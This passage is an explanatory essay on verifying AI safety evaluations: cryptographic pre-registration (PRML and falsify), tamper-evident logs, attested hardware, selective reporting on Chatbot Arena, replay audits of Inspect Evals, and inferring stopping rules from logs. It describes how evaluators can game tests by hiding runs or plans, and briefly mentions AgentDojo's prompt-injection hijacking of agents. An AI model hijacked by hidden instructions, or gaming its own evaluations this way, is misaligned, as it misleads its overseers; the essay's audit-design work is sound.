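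Time is a harder constraint. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol poorly suits evaluations on very short timelines, which outside evaluators often face. A team with little time could still register a single page giving the number of attempts, the pass mark and the deadline, which would include most of what an auditor needs to identify the stopping rule.

The usefulness of any plan or amendment depends on its date. If evaluators filed an extension to 93 attempts before the failure at attempt 30, they chose it without knowing the result, but if they filed the same text an hour later, they were responding to the failure. PREP-Eval lets evaluators use an ordinary version control system. If that system belongs to the company whose model is being tested, an auditor has to rely on the company's own clock.

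## PRML and tamper-evident logs: proving the plan came first

Whoever controls a repository in a version control system such as Git can later rebuild its whole history with different dates. An outsider can rule this out only by holding something from the time, such as a copy of the plan. With cryptography, a short string of characters can replace that copy, so an evaluator can prove what a plan contained on a certain day without having shown it to anyone.

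### Hashes, commitments and timestamps

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A tiny change to the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. The documentation for falsify, a program for registering evaluation plans, includes a plan that requires an accuracy of at least 0.85. Its fingerprint begins 9cb2a71b, but if someone changes 0.85 to 0.80, the fingerprint begins 77559d46.

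An evaluator can publish the fingerprint of a plan while keeping the plan itself private, which cryptographers call a commitment. When the evaluator later reveals the plan, anyone can compute its fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. A short plan may be guessed before then. If a developer suspects that the plan is one sentence giving the number of attempts and the failures allowed, it can compute the fingerprint of every likely version until one matches. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to the plan before computing the fingerprint, then revealing the string along with the plan.

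A commitment still needs a date from someone other than the evaluator. RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, describes how to get one. The evaluator sends the plan's fingerprint, but not the plan itself, to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the time and returns both with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the authority can produce. This signed timestamp proves that the plan existed by the stated time, provided the authority is honest and has kept its signing key safe. It doesn't show how the plan reached its final form. *Proof of Process* (2026), an IETF draft, not a standard, notes the same limit.

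### A four-entry log worked by hand

A timestamped plan covers one document. To record a series of runs, an evaluator needs a log in which later changes leave traces. Real logs use SHA-256, which is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy formula that combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 31 and the second by 17, adding the results and keeping the last three digits.

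Suppose an evaluator logs four runs, recording the attempts and failures in each. Combining those two numbers gives the entry's fingerprint.

| Entry | Attempts | Failures | Fingerprint of the entry | Running fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 291 | 291 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | 716 | 193 |
| 3 | 59 | 4 | 897 | 232 |
| 4 | 93 | 1 | 900 | 492 |

The last column is a hash chain. Each number after the first combines the number above it with the new entry's fingerprint. For entry 2, 31 × 291 + 17 × 716 = 21,193, which gives 193. The final number, 492, therefore depends on all four entries and their order.

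An auditor writes down 492, the last number in the log's chain. The evaluator then deletes entry 2, a run abandoned after two failures in 22 attempts. When the auditor recalculates the chain from the remaining entries, the numbers are 291, 270 and 670. The last number no longer matches, so the auditor knows somebody has altered the log.

Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to work through all the later entries. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the work by combining fingerprints in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one number is left. That number is the root. For the original log:

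- Entries 1 and 2: 291 and 716 give 193.
- Entries 3 and 4: 897 and 900 give 107.
- Root: 193 and 107 give 802.

Suppose an auditor holds only the root and wants to know whether the log contains the run with one failure in 93 attempts. The evaluator supplies two numbers, 897 and 193. The auditor calculates 900 from the entry, combines 897 with 900 to get 107, and combines 193 with 107 to get 802. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries to check it.

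A consistency proof shows that the current log extends an earlier one. If the auditor saved the root when the log had two entries, that root was 193. The evaluator now supplies 107, and the auditor combines it with 193 to get 802. If the evaluator had deleted entry 2 since then, the three remaining entries would have a root of 670, and with a secure hash the evaluator could not connect that root to 193.

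The toy formula isn't secure, because a run of 636 attempts with no failures has the same fingerprint, 716, as the run with two failures in 22 attempts. The evaluator could swap them without changing the root. SHA-256 makes finding such a pair impractical.

This works only if someone outside holds an earlier fingerprint. An evaluator who controls every copy can delete entry 2, recalculate the rest and present an internally consistent log. An auditor who saved only the fingerprint after entry 1 would also miss the deletion, because the shortened log still starts with 291. Catching optional stopping would require the evaluator to log each attempt as it happens and send out fingerprints during the run, before anyone decides whether to continue.

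Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described this kind of auditing in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that nobody could trust whoever kept the log, so auditors would keep asking for proof that particular entries were still there and that the log agreed with its earlier versions. They estimated that proving a particular event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with their tree.

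### Public transparency logs

The best-known use of these trees is in website security. Browsers rely on certificates, in which a recognised company vouches for a website's identity. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper later specified a system of public logs in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Anyone can inspect these logs, and website owners can search them for certificates they never ordered.

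The operator of such a log could still show one version to most people and another to a chosen victim, and each version would pass its own consistency checks. To detect this, outsiders compare the signed roots they have received, or independent witnesses countersign each root.

Certificate Transparency also works because browsers enforce it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging, so an attacker gains little by keeping a false certificate out of the log. In AI evaluation, nobody has a comparable role in rejecting results that lack evidence of a logged plan.

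### What PRML fixes before a run

PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, applies these methods to evaluation plans. Cüneyt Öztürk, a software developer, published the format in 2026 along with falsify, a free program for using it. Writing as sk8ordie84 in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, he lists the required contents of a manifest, the short file that holds the plan. It has nine top-level fields:

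- the version of the format, an identifier for the claim and the time of creation
- the metric, the comparator (such as "at least") and the threshold
- the dataset, with its fingerprint
- the seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices so that others can repeat them
- the producer, meaning the person or organisation making the claim

The evaluator fills in the fields and locks the file with falsify, which calculates and saves the file's SHA-256 fingerprint. The evaluator can also send the manifest to a public registry, which obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and adds an entry to Rekor, a transparency log run by the open-source project Sigstore. One of Öztürk's published receipts is for entry 76,716,892. An inclusion proof for that entry would take about 27 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. Evaluators who don't want to reveal the plan can publish only the fingerprint and the timestamps.

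After the run, the evaluator enters the observed result. If the plan required 0.85 and the result is 0.934, falsify prints PASS. A result below 0.85 gives FAIL. If someone has changed the threshold to 0.80 since the plan was locked, falsify prints TAMPERED, even though 0.934 would have passed under either threshold.

The method works only if the same plan always produces the same bytes. Thresholds of 1 and 1.0 mean the same thing to a reader but have different fingerprints, so PRML prescribes one exact way to write each manifest. In *I implemented PRML in two languages*, Öztürk reports that his first version left gaps. When he rewrote the program in JavaScript, it turned 1.0 into 1 and rounded a 20-digit seed to a number 385 too high. Both errors changed the fingerprint, so an auditor using that program would have reported tampering with an unchanged plan. He later fixed these faults, and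 by November 2026 his four versions of the program agreed on 21 published test files.

Evaluators can change a plan by filing a new manifest that contains the fingerprint of the old one, which preserves the order of the amendments. But to show whether an extension to 93 attempts came before or after the failure at attempt 30, they also need outside timestamps for the attempts.

### No field for the stopping rule

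None of the nine required fields specifies the number of attempts or when to stop. An evaluator could lock a threshold of "less than 5% compliance" and then decide during the run whether to stop at 59, 93 or 124 attempts, and the manifest would remain valid.

An evaluator can fix the sample size through the dataset fingerprint. In a hypothetical case, the evaluator could draw 93 prompts, save them in a file and use that file as the dataset. The metric would be the number of failures, the comparator "at most" and the threshold 1. If the evaluator tries each prompt exactly once, the manifest has fixed the sample size and the pass mark. Somebody would still have to confirm that the log contains one result for each of the 93 prompts.

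Öztürk has also written an adapter for Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations. The adapter, described in falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, accepts a planned sample size (500 in the example). A pass requires a matching fingerprint and a result that meets the threshold. It is unclear from the instructions whether the program also compares the planned sample size with the number of samples in the log. Even if it does, an auditor can't tell from the sample size whether the evaluator would have stopped earlier after good results.

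An auditor also has to check that each fingerprint in the manifest belongs to the right data. Öztürk's sample manifest names a well-known image collection as its dataset but gives the fingerprint of an empty file, presumably as a placeholder. The manifest would lock just as securely with the wrong fingerprint, and only someone who fingerprinted the actual images would notice the mismatch.

### From the locked plan to the result

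Öztürk says in the documentation for falsify that a receipt doesn't show that the run took place after the timestamp or that the reported result is true. Whoever ran the test supplies the result. He pointed out in his earlier post that anyone with the manifest, the dataset and the model could repeat the calculation. Auditors of a commercial model often lack at least one of these.

In May 2026, Öztürk locked his own prediction that PRML would attract at least three outside contributors within 14 days. Two days before the deadline, he discovered that the registry's code had counted eight separate producers when the correct number was two. The lock had protected the prediction but not the code that measured the outcome. He corrected the code, and the final count of outside contributors was zero.

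In August 2026, he said the main technical gap was the lack of a link between a plan and the evidence from its run. By November, falsify had commands to mark the start and finish of a run and to verify the link. The documentation still included a warning that a receipt doesn't show when the run happened.

A public random number can help show that the plan came before the run. Some organisations publish unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. If the evaluator agrees to choose the prompts using the first such number published after the plan's timestamp, nobody can know the selection before the plan is locked. Outputs from an earlier run would then usually be for the wrong prompts, unless the evaluator had already tried the whole set. PRML does not require this, and the evaluator usually chooses the seed.

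### Three rules in 29 case studies

To show why evaluators need such a format, Öztürk read all 29 case studies published in the 2025 and 2026 rounds of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme in which companies have their AI applications tested. He looked in each for the rule that separated a good result from a bad one. He could recover it in three, and only one case study stated a numerical threshold.

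The count concerns pass marks, so it doesn't measure how many case studies disclosed a stopping rule. It also covers only what the companies published. In its overview of the sandbox, the AI Verify Foundation includes thresholds among the details of a test, but says that participants publish limited details and not the actual results. Some of the other 26 may have had clear rules they kept private. Öztürk also has a commercial interest in the answer, but he published his classification of each document, so others can challenge it.

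He also cites a reporting scheme from June 2026 that includes a field for pre-registration. Its developers checked 635 benchmarks and found that field empty for all of them. The two counts suggest that outsiders can rarely learn from public documents what an evaluator decided beforehand.

### Who uses PRML

Almost nobody uses PRML so far. Öztürk wrote all four versions of the program himself, drafting much of the code with AI assistants. According to the documentation, nobody else has written an independent version. The format appears in several official catalogues and registries, but he says these listings do not count as adoption. He developed PRML without outside funding and sells a related service through his Estonian company, Falsify OÜ. For a fixed price, the customer gets a signed record of one decision to accept an AI system, including the plan that both sides agreed on before testing.

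In September 2026 Öztürk asked for $6,000 to pay someone else to try to break the format. *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* sets aside $1,500 of this to test whether one sealed commitment could match two different plans. That would be a serious flaw, because an evaluator could choose between the plans after seeing the results. Öztürk worries more that the format might pass the review and still have no users but himself.

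He has also set a stopping rule for the project. He will limit himself to maintenance unless, by 1 February 2027, at least one organisation requires a PRML receipt, one paid engagement using PRML closes, or one evaluation framework includes PRML as an option. The original deadline was 1 December 2026, and the only test was adoption by a framework. In August he announced the later date and the broader criteria, saying that an internal record already contained both changes. An outsider would need a timestamped copy of that record to confirm this. The December date became an interim review at which he planned to make no decision, and no result appears to be public.

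One assurance company gave him a reason to doubt demand for the format, telling him that its assessment plans already fixed the criteria before testing. A client who has signed such a plan has a dated copy and may not need a hash. The format is more useful to outsiders who weren't party to the agreement and receive the report months later.

### What an intact log can leave out

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead an auditor about the stopping rule. Suppose again that a model complies with exactly 5% of harmful requests.

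The evaluator might make several runs and enter only one that passes. This raises the chance of a wrong pass just as reporting the best of ten registered runs does, but the log has no record of the other runs.

An evaluator could register several plans and reveal only one. They could seal plans for 59 attempts with no failures, 93 with one and 124 with two, then reveal whichever the model satisfies first. All three receipts would be genuine, but the chance of a wrong pass would be 9.3%, the same as for an evaluator who had no plan and kept testing. PRML's identifiers wouldn't expose the hidden plans, because they contain random digits and a missing identifier leaves no gap. The instructions for the Inspect adapter treat selective publication as a matter of conduct that the format cannot settle.

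A pilot before the commitment is harder to detect. The evaluator could try five seeds, each selecting a different set of 59 prompts from a large collection, with a 22% chance that at least one set produces no failures. If the model gives the same answers each time, the evaluator can register the lucky seed, repeat the run and obtain a genuine PASS. Pilots also have legitimate uses, such as finding broken tasks. In October 2026, Öztürk timestamped six pass marks for a text watermark test before what he calls the main run. He later reported that 8 of 12 outcomes had met them. A receipt can't show whether smaller runs came first, or what anyone learned from them.

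Finally, the evaluator might make a false entry at the time, such as recording a refusal when the model had complied, and the log will preserve it just as it would a true one.

| What the log misses | Possible remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A run that the evaluator never entered | An outsider issues a consecutive number before each run, and the evaluator must account for every number | The evaluator starts a run without asking for a number |
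| Several registered plans, only one revealed | The registry publishes how many commitments each evaluator has made for each model | The evaluator registers some plans under another name |
| A pilot before the commitment | Attested hardware holds the prompts and releases no results until after the commitment | The evaluator learns enough from similar prompts elsewhere |
| A false entry | Attested hardware runs the test and writes the log itself | The program or the hardware has a flaw |

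RFC 3161 timestamps can't replace the consecutive numbers, because their serial numbers must be unique but needn't be consecutive or tied to a particular evaluator. Someone would have to issue consecutive numbers specifically for evaluation runs, and the model's provider would have to refuse requests without one. This could work for an outside evaluator who reaches the model through the developer's servers. But a developer testing its own model controls those servers, so an auditor would also need to compare the numbers with the records of computing use.

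A public count of commitments is easier to arrange. If an auditor has seen one plan for a model and the registry shows that the evaluator sealed three, the auditor can ask to see the other two. Öztürk's ideas for a later version of PRML include a field for the total number of entries in a set of claims, meant to make selective disclosure harder.

### Attested hardware and the double-blind pilot

Attested hardware is a processor that can prove which program it is running. It isolates part of its memory from the rest of the machine, calculates a fingerprint of the program it loads there, and signs the fingerprint with a key protected by the hardware. An outsider who has inspected the program can check that the fingerprint matches. Even the machine's owner should be unable to change the program unnoticed or read the data in the isolated memory.

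In principle, such a program could enforce a stopping rule. It could select 93 prompts, try each one once, record the results and release nothing until the end. Nobody would see the failure at attempt 30 until the run was over, so it couldn't influence whether the run continued. The program would write the log, rather than a person with an interest in the outcome.

The machine's owner could still switch it off and start again. A program that begins afresh each time has no record of earlier runs, so it would have to register every start in an outside log before its first attempt. The method also depends on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly isolated memory. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the underlying hardware ready for practical use, but says that somebody still has to build and test the tools that evaluations would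 need. The paper is mainly about letting outsiders examine a model's internal calculations without seeing its trade secrets.

Google DeepMind has tried part of this approach on a commercial model. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The partners' confidential prompts were run on the model inside a protected environment on Google's cloud. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

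The aim was to stop a developer from preparing a model for questions it had already seen. Google also can't run a pilot with prompts it doesn't have. An evaluator who holds the prompts could still repeat the test and report only one result. Isaac and colleagues leave the methodology to a separate technical report. Their announcement doesn't give the number of runs or mention a count of starts or a stopping rule, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone abandoned a run. To show that, the protected program would have to publish a record of every start, with the number of attempts completed and the reason each run ended.

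## Chatbot Arena and Inspect Evals: what outsiders recovered from public records

Most AI evaluations have neither a locked plan nor a count of starts, so outsiders must rely on the records evaluators leave behind. Two published audits show how much outsiders can recover from them. One looked for unpublished entries on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, and the other tried to recalculate published results from Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. Neither tried to recover the stopping rule of a safety evaluation, but an auditor who did would face the same two problems: some results never reach the public record, and much of the rest doesn't survive.

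### Finding models that the public data left out

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the group that runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. If two models have strengths a and b, the first should win with probability

**1 / (1 + e^(b − a))**

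LMArena finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a more familiar scale. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few developers had tested many private variants at once and published only the score they liked best. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

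The team collected about two million votes that LMArena had released or shared with Cohere, along with 14,300 entries from old versions of the leaderboard. The private variants were missing from these records because LMArena had removed their contests, so the researchers made their own record. From January to March 2025, their script took part in about 150 contests a day, 5,864 in all. It asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so the script shouldn't have affected the ranking.

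When a code-named model's responses consistently named the same developer, the team attributed the model to that developer. They attributed 27 variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The paper's appendix lists all 27 code names. Another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Google had ten variants and Amazon seven. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the figure of 27 but identifies the developer only as "one provider".

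The count is an estimate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and it may well be too low. The team left fourteen code-named models unidentified, including "anonymous-engine-1", although it attributed "anonymous-engine-2" to Meta. The script found six variants from Cohere, while LMArena counted nine over a slightly longer period.

An auditor with only the released data could not have made this count a few months later. LMArena (2025) says in its leaderboard policy, updated that September, that anyone can audit the leaderboard using publicly released data. Auditors can check the published scores this way, but they cannot count the variants behind a score if the data omit private contests.

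### How much choosing the best one helps

If a developer enters several identical models, some will score higher than others by luck, so the best score will usually be too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two models, 1.54 for the best of ten, 2.0 for the best of 27 and 2.25 for the best of 50. The gain in points depends on how widely the scores vary.

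Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from choosing the best-scoring variant, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points for ten variants in the summary of findings, and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. These would need standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so the result has nothing to do with the real Arena. The simulation shows that choosing the best score inflates it, but is poor evidence of how much.

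The researchers also ran two small experiments on the Arena. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the first two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer still benefits from being able to publish the higher of two noisy scores.

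LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high and the best of 27 about 13. This part of the gain disappears as new votes come in, because the model wasn't chosen based on those votes.

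Larger gains have to come from real differences between variants. LMArena sees selecting among variants as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues answer that choosing by Arena score favours whatever appeals to Arena voters, and that developers who enter only one model are at a disadvantage. A variant chosen this way may be the best at winning votes but not at anything else.

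The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 on testing unreleased models, and that any developer can enter as many variants as the system has room for. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

Before LMArena changed its policy, a model tested before release could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, including votes that had helped the developer choose it. LMArena then promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time, and have developers disclose how many variants they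 had tested.

New votes can correct an inflated score even if nobody knows how many variants the developer discarded. A safety auditor with access to the model could also correct one by retesting the model on new prompts.

### Stopping is different from leaving results out

The developers on the Arena reported selectively, which is easy to confuse with optional stopping. An evaluator who abandons a run after a few failures and starts another has stopped optionally. Readers still have all the data if the report includes both runs, but an evaluator who reports only the second has also reported selectively, by leaving out some of the evidence.

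Both sides of the dispute over stopping rules object to this, because the stopping rule principle applies only to complete data. Suppose again that a model complies with either 1% or 5% of harmful requests, and the evaluator reports 59 attempts with no failures.

| What actually happened | How many times as probable at 1% as at 5% |
|---|---|
| The evaluator made only this run | 11.4 |
| The evaluator had also made an earlier run with four failures in 59 attempts | 0.18 |
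| The evaluator made ten runs of 59 and reported a clean one, withholding the other nine results | 2.6 |

In the second case, the report favours the 1% rate, but the complete data favour the 5% rate by nearly six to one. The third figure compares the chances of getting at least one clean run in ten, which are almost 100% at a 1% rate and 39% at a 5% rate. Even a Bayesian needs to know how many runs there were when results are withheld.

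The same reasoning applies to the Cohere model that the researchers entered twice. The best estimate of its strength, using all the votes, is about 1,060, so publishing only the score of 1,069 would discard roughly half the evidence. When the variants differ, readers can still use the unpublished scores to estimate how much such variants usually vary, and therefore how far to discount the highest score.

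### When the Arena stops collecting votes

Singh and colleagues came closer to checking a stopping rule when they looked at how LMArena retires models. Under the written policy, LMArena may retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series has two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offer better models at the same price or less. "Better" means a higher Arena score, so the results help determine when voting ends.

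Old versions of the leaderboard preserved each model's vote count over time. From these, the researchers concluded that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although LMArena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Some of the 205 didn't meet the written criteria for retirement. Those criteria were hard to check because "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough, and because many models have no obvious price on a site where people use them for free.

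Vote counts can show that LMArena stopped testing a model, but not why. For example, the developer may have withdrawn it. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models and explain more clearly how it retires them.

This analysis compared a published rule with what the operators did, using records kept for another purpose. An auditor could do something similar with a safety evaluation if the evaluator had published a rule and the record showed how many attempts each run contained.

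### Recalculating claims from Inspect Evals

In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) asked how often the records are good enough to replay a published result, meaning to recalculate it. They studied one fixed version of the code for Inspect Evals, a community collection of evaluations for the British AI Security Institute's Inspect framework. Of the 129 evaluations it contained, they excluded one they had already audited and four that depended on at least one downloaded file that might since have changed, which left 124.

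For each evaluation, they searched the code and the papers, documentation and datasets linked to it. They then went through a fixed series of checks:

- Do the surviving materials identify the exact version of the evaluation?
- Is there one definite claim to recalculate, and is it clear what it measures?
- Have the original results for the systems being compared survived?
- Can the scoring method still run on those results?
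- Which reasonable interpretations of the scoring method should count?

An audit stopped at the first check it failed. If it passed every check, the researchers recalculated the claim under each interpretation they had accepted. The audit then counted as complete, even if the results differed or the full logs had not survived.

The outsiders completed 14 audits and stopped 110. They had set aside ten evaluations as a random sample. Of the 103 stopped audits outside that sample, 47 failed because the evidence couldn't be tied to a definite version, and 35 because there were no results for different systems on the same tasks. Nine lacked the decisions of the judge model, a second AI model that graded the answers. The other twelve had problems such as unclear claims or no rule for missing results.

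The random sample contained two evaluations from each of five groups. Three of the ten audits were complete. In the whole collection, 14 of 124 evaluations (11%) can be replayed. The sample's 30% doesn't apply to the collection because the groups ranged in size from 4 to 47. Six of the other seven audits stopped because records were missing. The seventh, BOLD, stopped mainly because its three measures didn't address the same question.

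| Evaluation | What the auditors would have needed |
|---|---|
| InterCode CTF (finding hidden "flags" in computer systems) | Results for each task, and a rule for an unfinished run |
| FrontierScience (expert science questions) | Answers from at least two systems, and the judge's decisions |
| Agent Bench (operating-system tasks) | The state in which each AI agent left the computer |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | The agents' final report files |
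| MMIU (questions about several images) | Each system's answers to the individual questions |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | Each system's answers, and the judge's decisions on 53 open-ended questions |
| BOLD (bias in generated text) | One common measure, and the original texts from at least two systems |

InterCode CTF is the closest case to an unknown stopping rule. Its documentation reports overall scores for two completed runs and says that a run of Google's Gemini ended after 42 of 78 tasks. Qin and Tong would neither count the 36 missing tasks as failures nor treat the 42 as a complete test. Even with the results of all 42, the success rate over the full 78 could vary by 46 percentage points, depending on the missing tasks. To narrow that range, an auditor would need to know why the run ended and whether the remaining tasks were harder.

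The three complete audits would have been little help with such questions, because they relied on summary tables. For TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the researchers had only rounded scores on 34 tasks. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 averaged 36% partial credit to Sonnet 4's 22%, but Sonnet fully completed five tasks and Haiku four. The table showed that the winner depends on the scoring method, but it didn't record the order or timing of the attempts.

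AgentDojo, the evaluation they had already audited, has a fuller record. It tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Public records contained 949 attempts involving Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the published attack success rate of 20.8% used only the 629 that the other two models had also made. Over all 949, the rate is 14.1%. The percentages imply that 131 attacks succeeded in the published set and only three in the other 320 attempts. Using the shared set is a sensible way to compare models, and because the excluded attempts are public, anyone can calculate how much this choice changes the rate.

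Qin and Tong searched only public sources, so an auditor inside a company might find records they couldn't. They also had to judge which interpretations were reasonable, and another team might judge differently. A stopped audit doesn't mean the evaluation was bad or its result was wrong. Rerunning the test wouldn't replace the missing evidence, because new data can't show what happened in the original run.

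### What an Inspect log stores

Inspect can record much more than these public releases contained. According to Qin and Tong, an Inspect log can hold the inputs, model outputs, correct answers, scores and other details of a run. It also stores several details relevant to stopping.

| In the log | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sample limit | Whether the evaluator asked for the whole dataset or only part of it | Why they chose that number, and what results they had already seen |
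| Planned repetitions of each task, called epochs | How many attempts a full run should contain | Whether an earlier run used a different number |
| Start and finish times | How long the run took, and where it comes among the surviving runs | Whether anyone looked at the results before it ended |
| Status, including cancellation | Whether the run finished, failed or ended early | Who cancelled it, and why |
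| Errors | What went wrong with the software | Whether the evaluator would have fixed the fault and continued if the results had been better |

An auditor can often use these entries to rule out some explanations for where a run ended. If the evaluator set a limit of 93 and the run finished normally at 93, nobody cut it short. But the evaluator may have chosen 93 after an earlier run went badly, and that run would be in a separate log, which may not have been kept.

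Qin and Tong also point out that even a complete log doesn't specify which published claim it is meant to support or which interpretations of the scoring are acceptable. Evaluators also don't publish every log. A developer could therefore use Inspect correctly, keep every file and still publish a figure that outsiders can't trace to a particular run.

### What Audit Cards ask about integrity

Reporting standards could require evaluators to fill some of these gaps. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for describing the circumstances of an AI audit. One of its six main parts covers the integrity of the process, including how the company chose the auditors, what conflicts of interest they had, how they were paid and what their contracts prevented them from saying.

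These integrity questions address a form of selective reporting that Staufer and colleagues call "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will give it a favourable verdict. But the questions don't cover how many auditors the company tried, how many runs the auditors started or what ended each run. The template's closest questions, under access and resources, are about how much time the auditors had and whether they could complete everything they had planned. An answer could show that a deadline ended the work, but only if the auditors also said what their plan was.

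Current reports rarely include even this much. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed, not on the quality of the evaluations, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.15 for integrity, the lowest of the nine categories, and 0.35 for access and resources. Only three reports gave any information about integrity, and it mostly concerned the people recruited for human comparison tests, not the auditors. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for reporting on integrity and two on access and resources.

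Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditors report how long they spent on an audit. Some of the ten specialists they interviewed wanted clearer guidance on how long audits should take. Reported times would be more useful to someone trying to recover a stopping rule if auditors also said how many runs they started and why each one ended.

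## A log that ends at attempt 59: inferring the rule from the record

The logs in this section are invented. A developer reports, with 95% confidence, that a model complies with less than 5% of harmful requests. The log contains 59 attempts and no failures. No testing plan survives, and an auditor wants to know why testing ended after attempt 59.

Fifty-nine is the smallest number of clean attempts that supports the claim. An evaluator planning the shortest possible test would choose it in advance, but an evaluator who recalculated the p-value after every attempt and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05 would produce the same log.

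### Scoring the candidate rules

The auditor can list the possible explanations for the stop at attempt 59 and score each one by the probability it gives to the recorded stopping decisions, here 58 to continue followed by one to stop. Fletcher assumes in his calculations that the details of the stopping rule are known, but an auditor without the evaluation's plan has to hold the data fixed and compare rules.

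| Candidate rule | Chance of stopping at 59, given 59 clean attempts |
|---|---|
| The evaluator fixed 59 attempts in advance | 1 |
| The evaluator stopped once the data supported the claim | 1 |
| Time or money ran out, at a point equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 200 | 1/200 |
| The evaluator learned something outside the log | Depends on the news; 1/200 if it was equally likely to arrive at any point from 1 to 200 |

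The log is therefore 200 times as likely under a fixed plan of 59 attempts, or under a rule of stopping once the claim was met, as under an arbitrary stop. We can't tell the first two rules apart from the log, because either was certain to produce it.

How much the log should change the auditor's mind depends on how plausible each stopping rule was beforehand. Outside evaluators often run out of time, so suppose the auditor begins 90% sure that a deadline ended the run, and gives a 5% chance each to the fixed plan and to stopping once the claim was met. After the log, the probability of a deadline falls to 4.3%. But that figure relies on the range of 1 to 200 attempts, which was a guess. If the evaluator's access allowed somewhere between 50 and 70 attempts, a deadline had a 1/21 chance of ending the run at 59, and the probability of a deadline falls only to 30%. To rule out a deadline, the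 auditor has to find out how many attempts the evaluator had time for.

A deadline rule also predicts when the run ends. Suppose the evaluator had eight hours of access and the last entry falls in the final minute. If the p-value ended the run, it could have ended in any of the 480 minutes, so the chance of it ending in the last one is 1 in 480. If the deadline ended the run, the chance of it ending at exactly 59 attempts is 1 in 200. With the timing included, the evidence favors the deadline by 2.4 to 1.

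The first row of the table can mislead because the auditor thought of "59 fixed in advance" only after seeing a log with 59 attempts, and a hypothesis fitted to the data will always predict them well. Many evaluators who plan ahead would round up to 60 or choose 100. If only a quarter would choose 59, the probability of this log under fixed planning in general is 1/4, and the log favors stopping once the claim was met over fixed planning by 4 to 1.

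The same objection applies to that rule if the evaluator could choose the claim afterwards. A clean run of 45 attempts supports "less than 5%" at 90% confidence, and a clean run of 29 supports "less than 10%" at 95%. An evaluator willing to report whichever claim the run supported could have stopped at any of several numbers, so a match with one of them is less striking.

### A second log from the same evaluator

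Suppose the auditor finds a log from the same evaluator's test of another model. It ends at attempt 93, with one failure at attempt 30. A plan to make 59 attempts every time can't explain this run. A rule of stopping as soon as the results support the claim would end it at exactly attempt 93, because one failure raises the number of attempts needed from 59 to 93.

The match depends on the failure coming within the first 59 attempts. To check this, the auditor needs the order of the attempts, which a summary such as "one failure in 93" leaves out.

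The evaluator could still have planned the two runs separately, with 59 attempts for one model and 93 for the other. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has a 55% chance of passing the 59-attempt plan and a 76% chance of passing a 93-attempt plan that allows one failure. An evaluator who had seen a good model fail the shorter plan might well have switched to the longer one for that honest reason.

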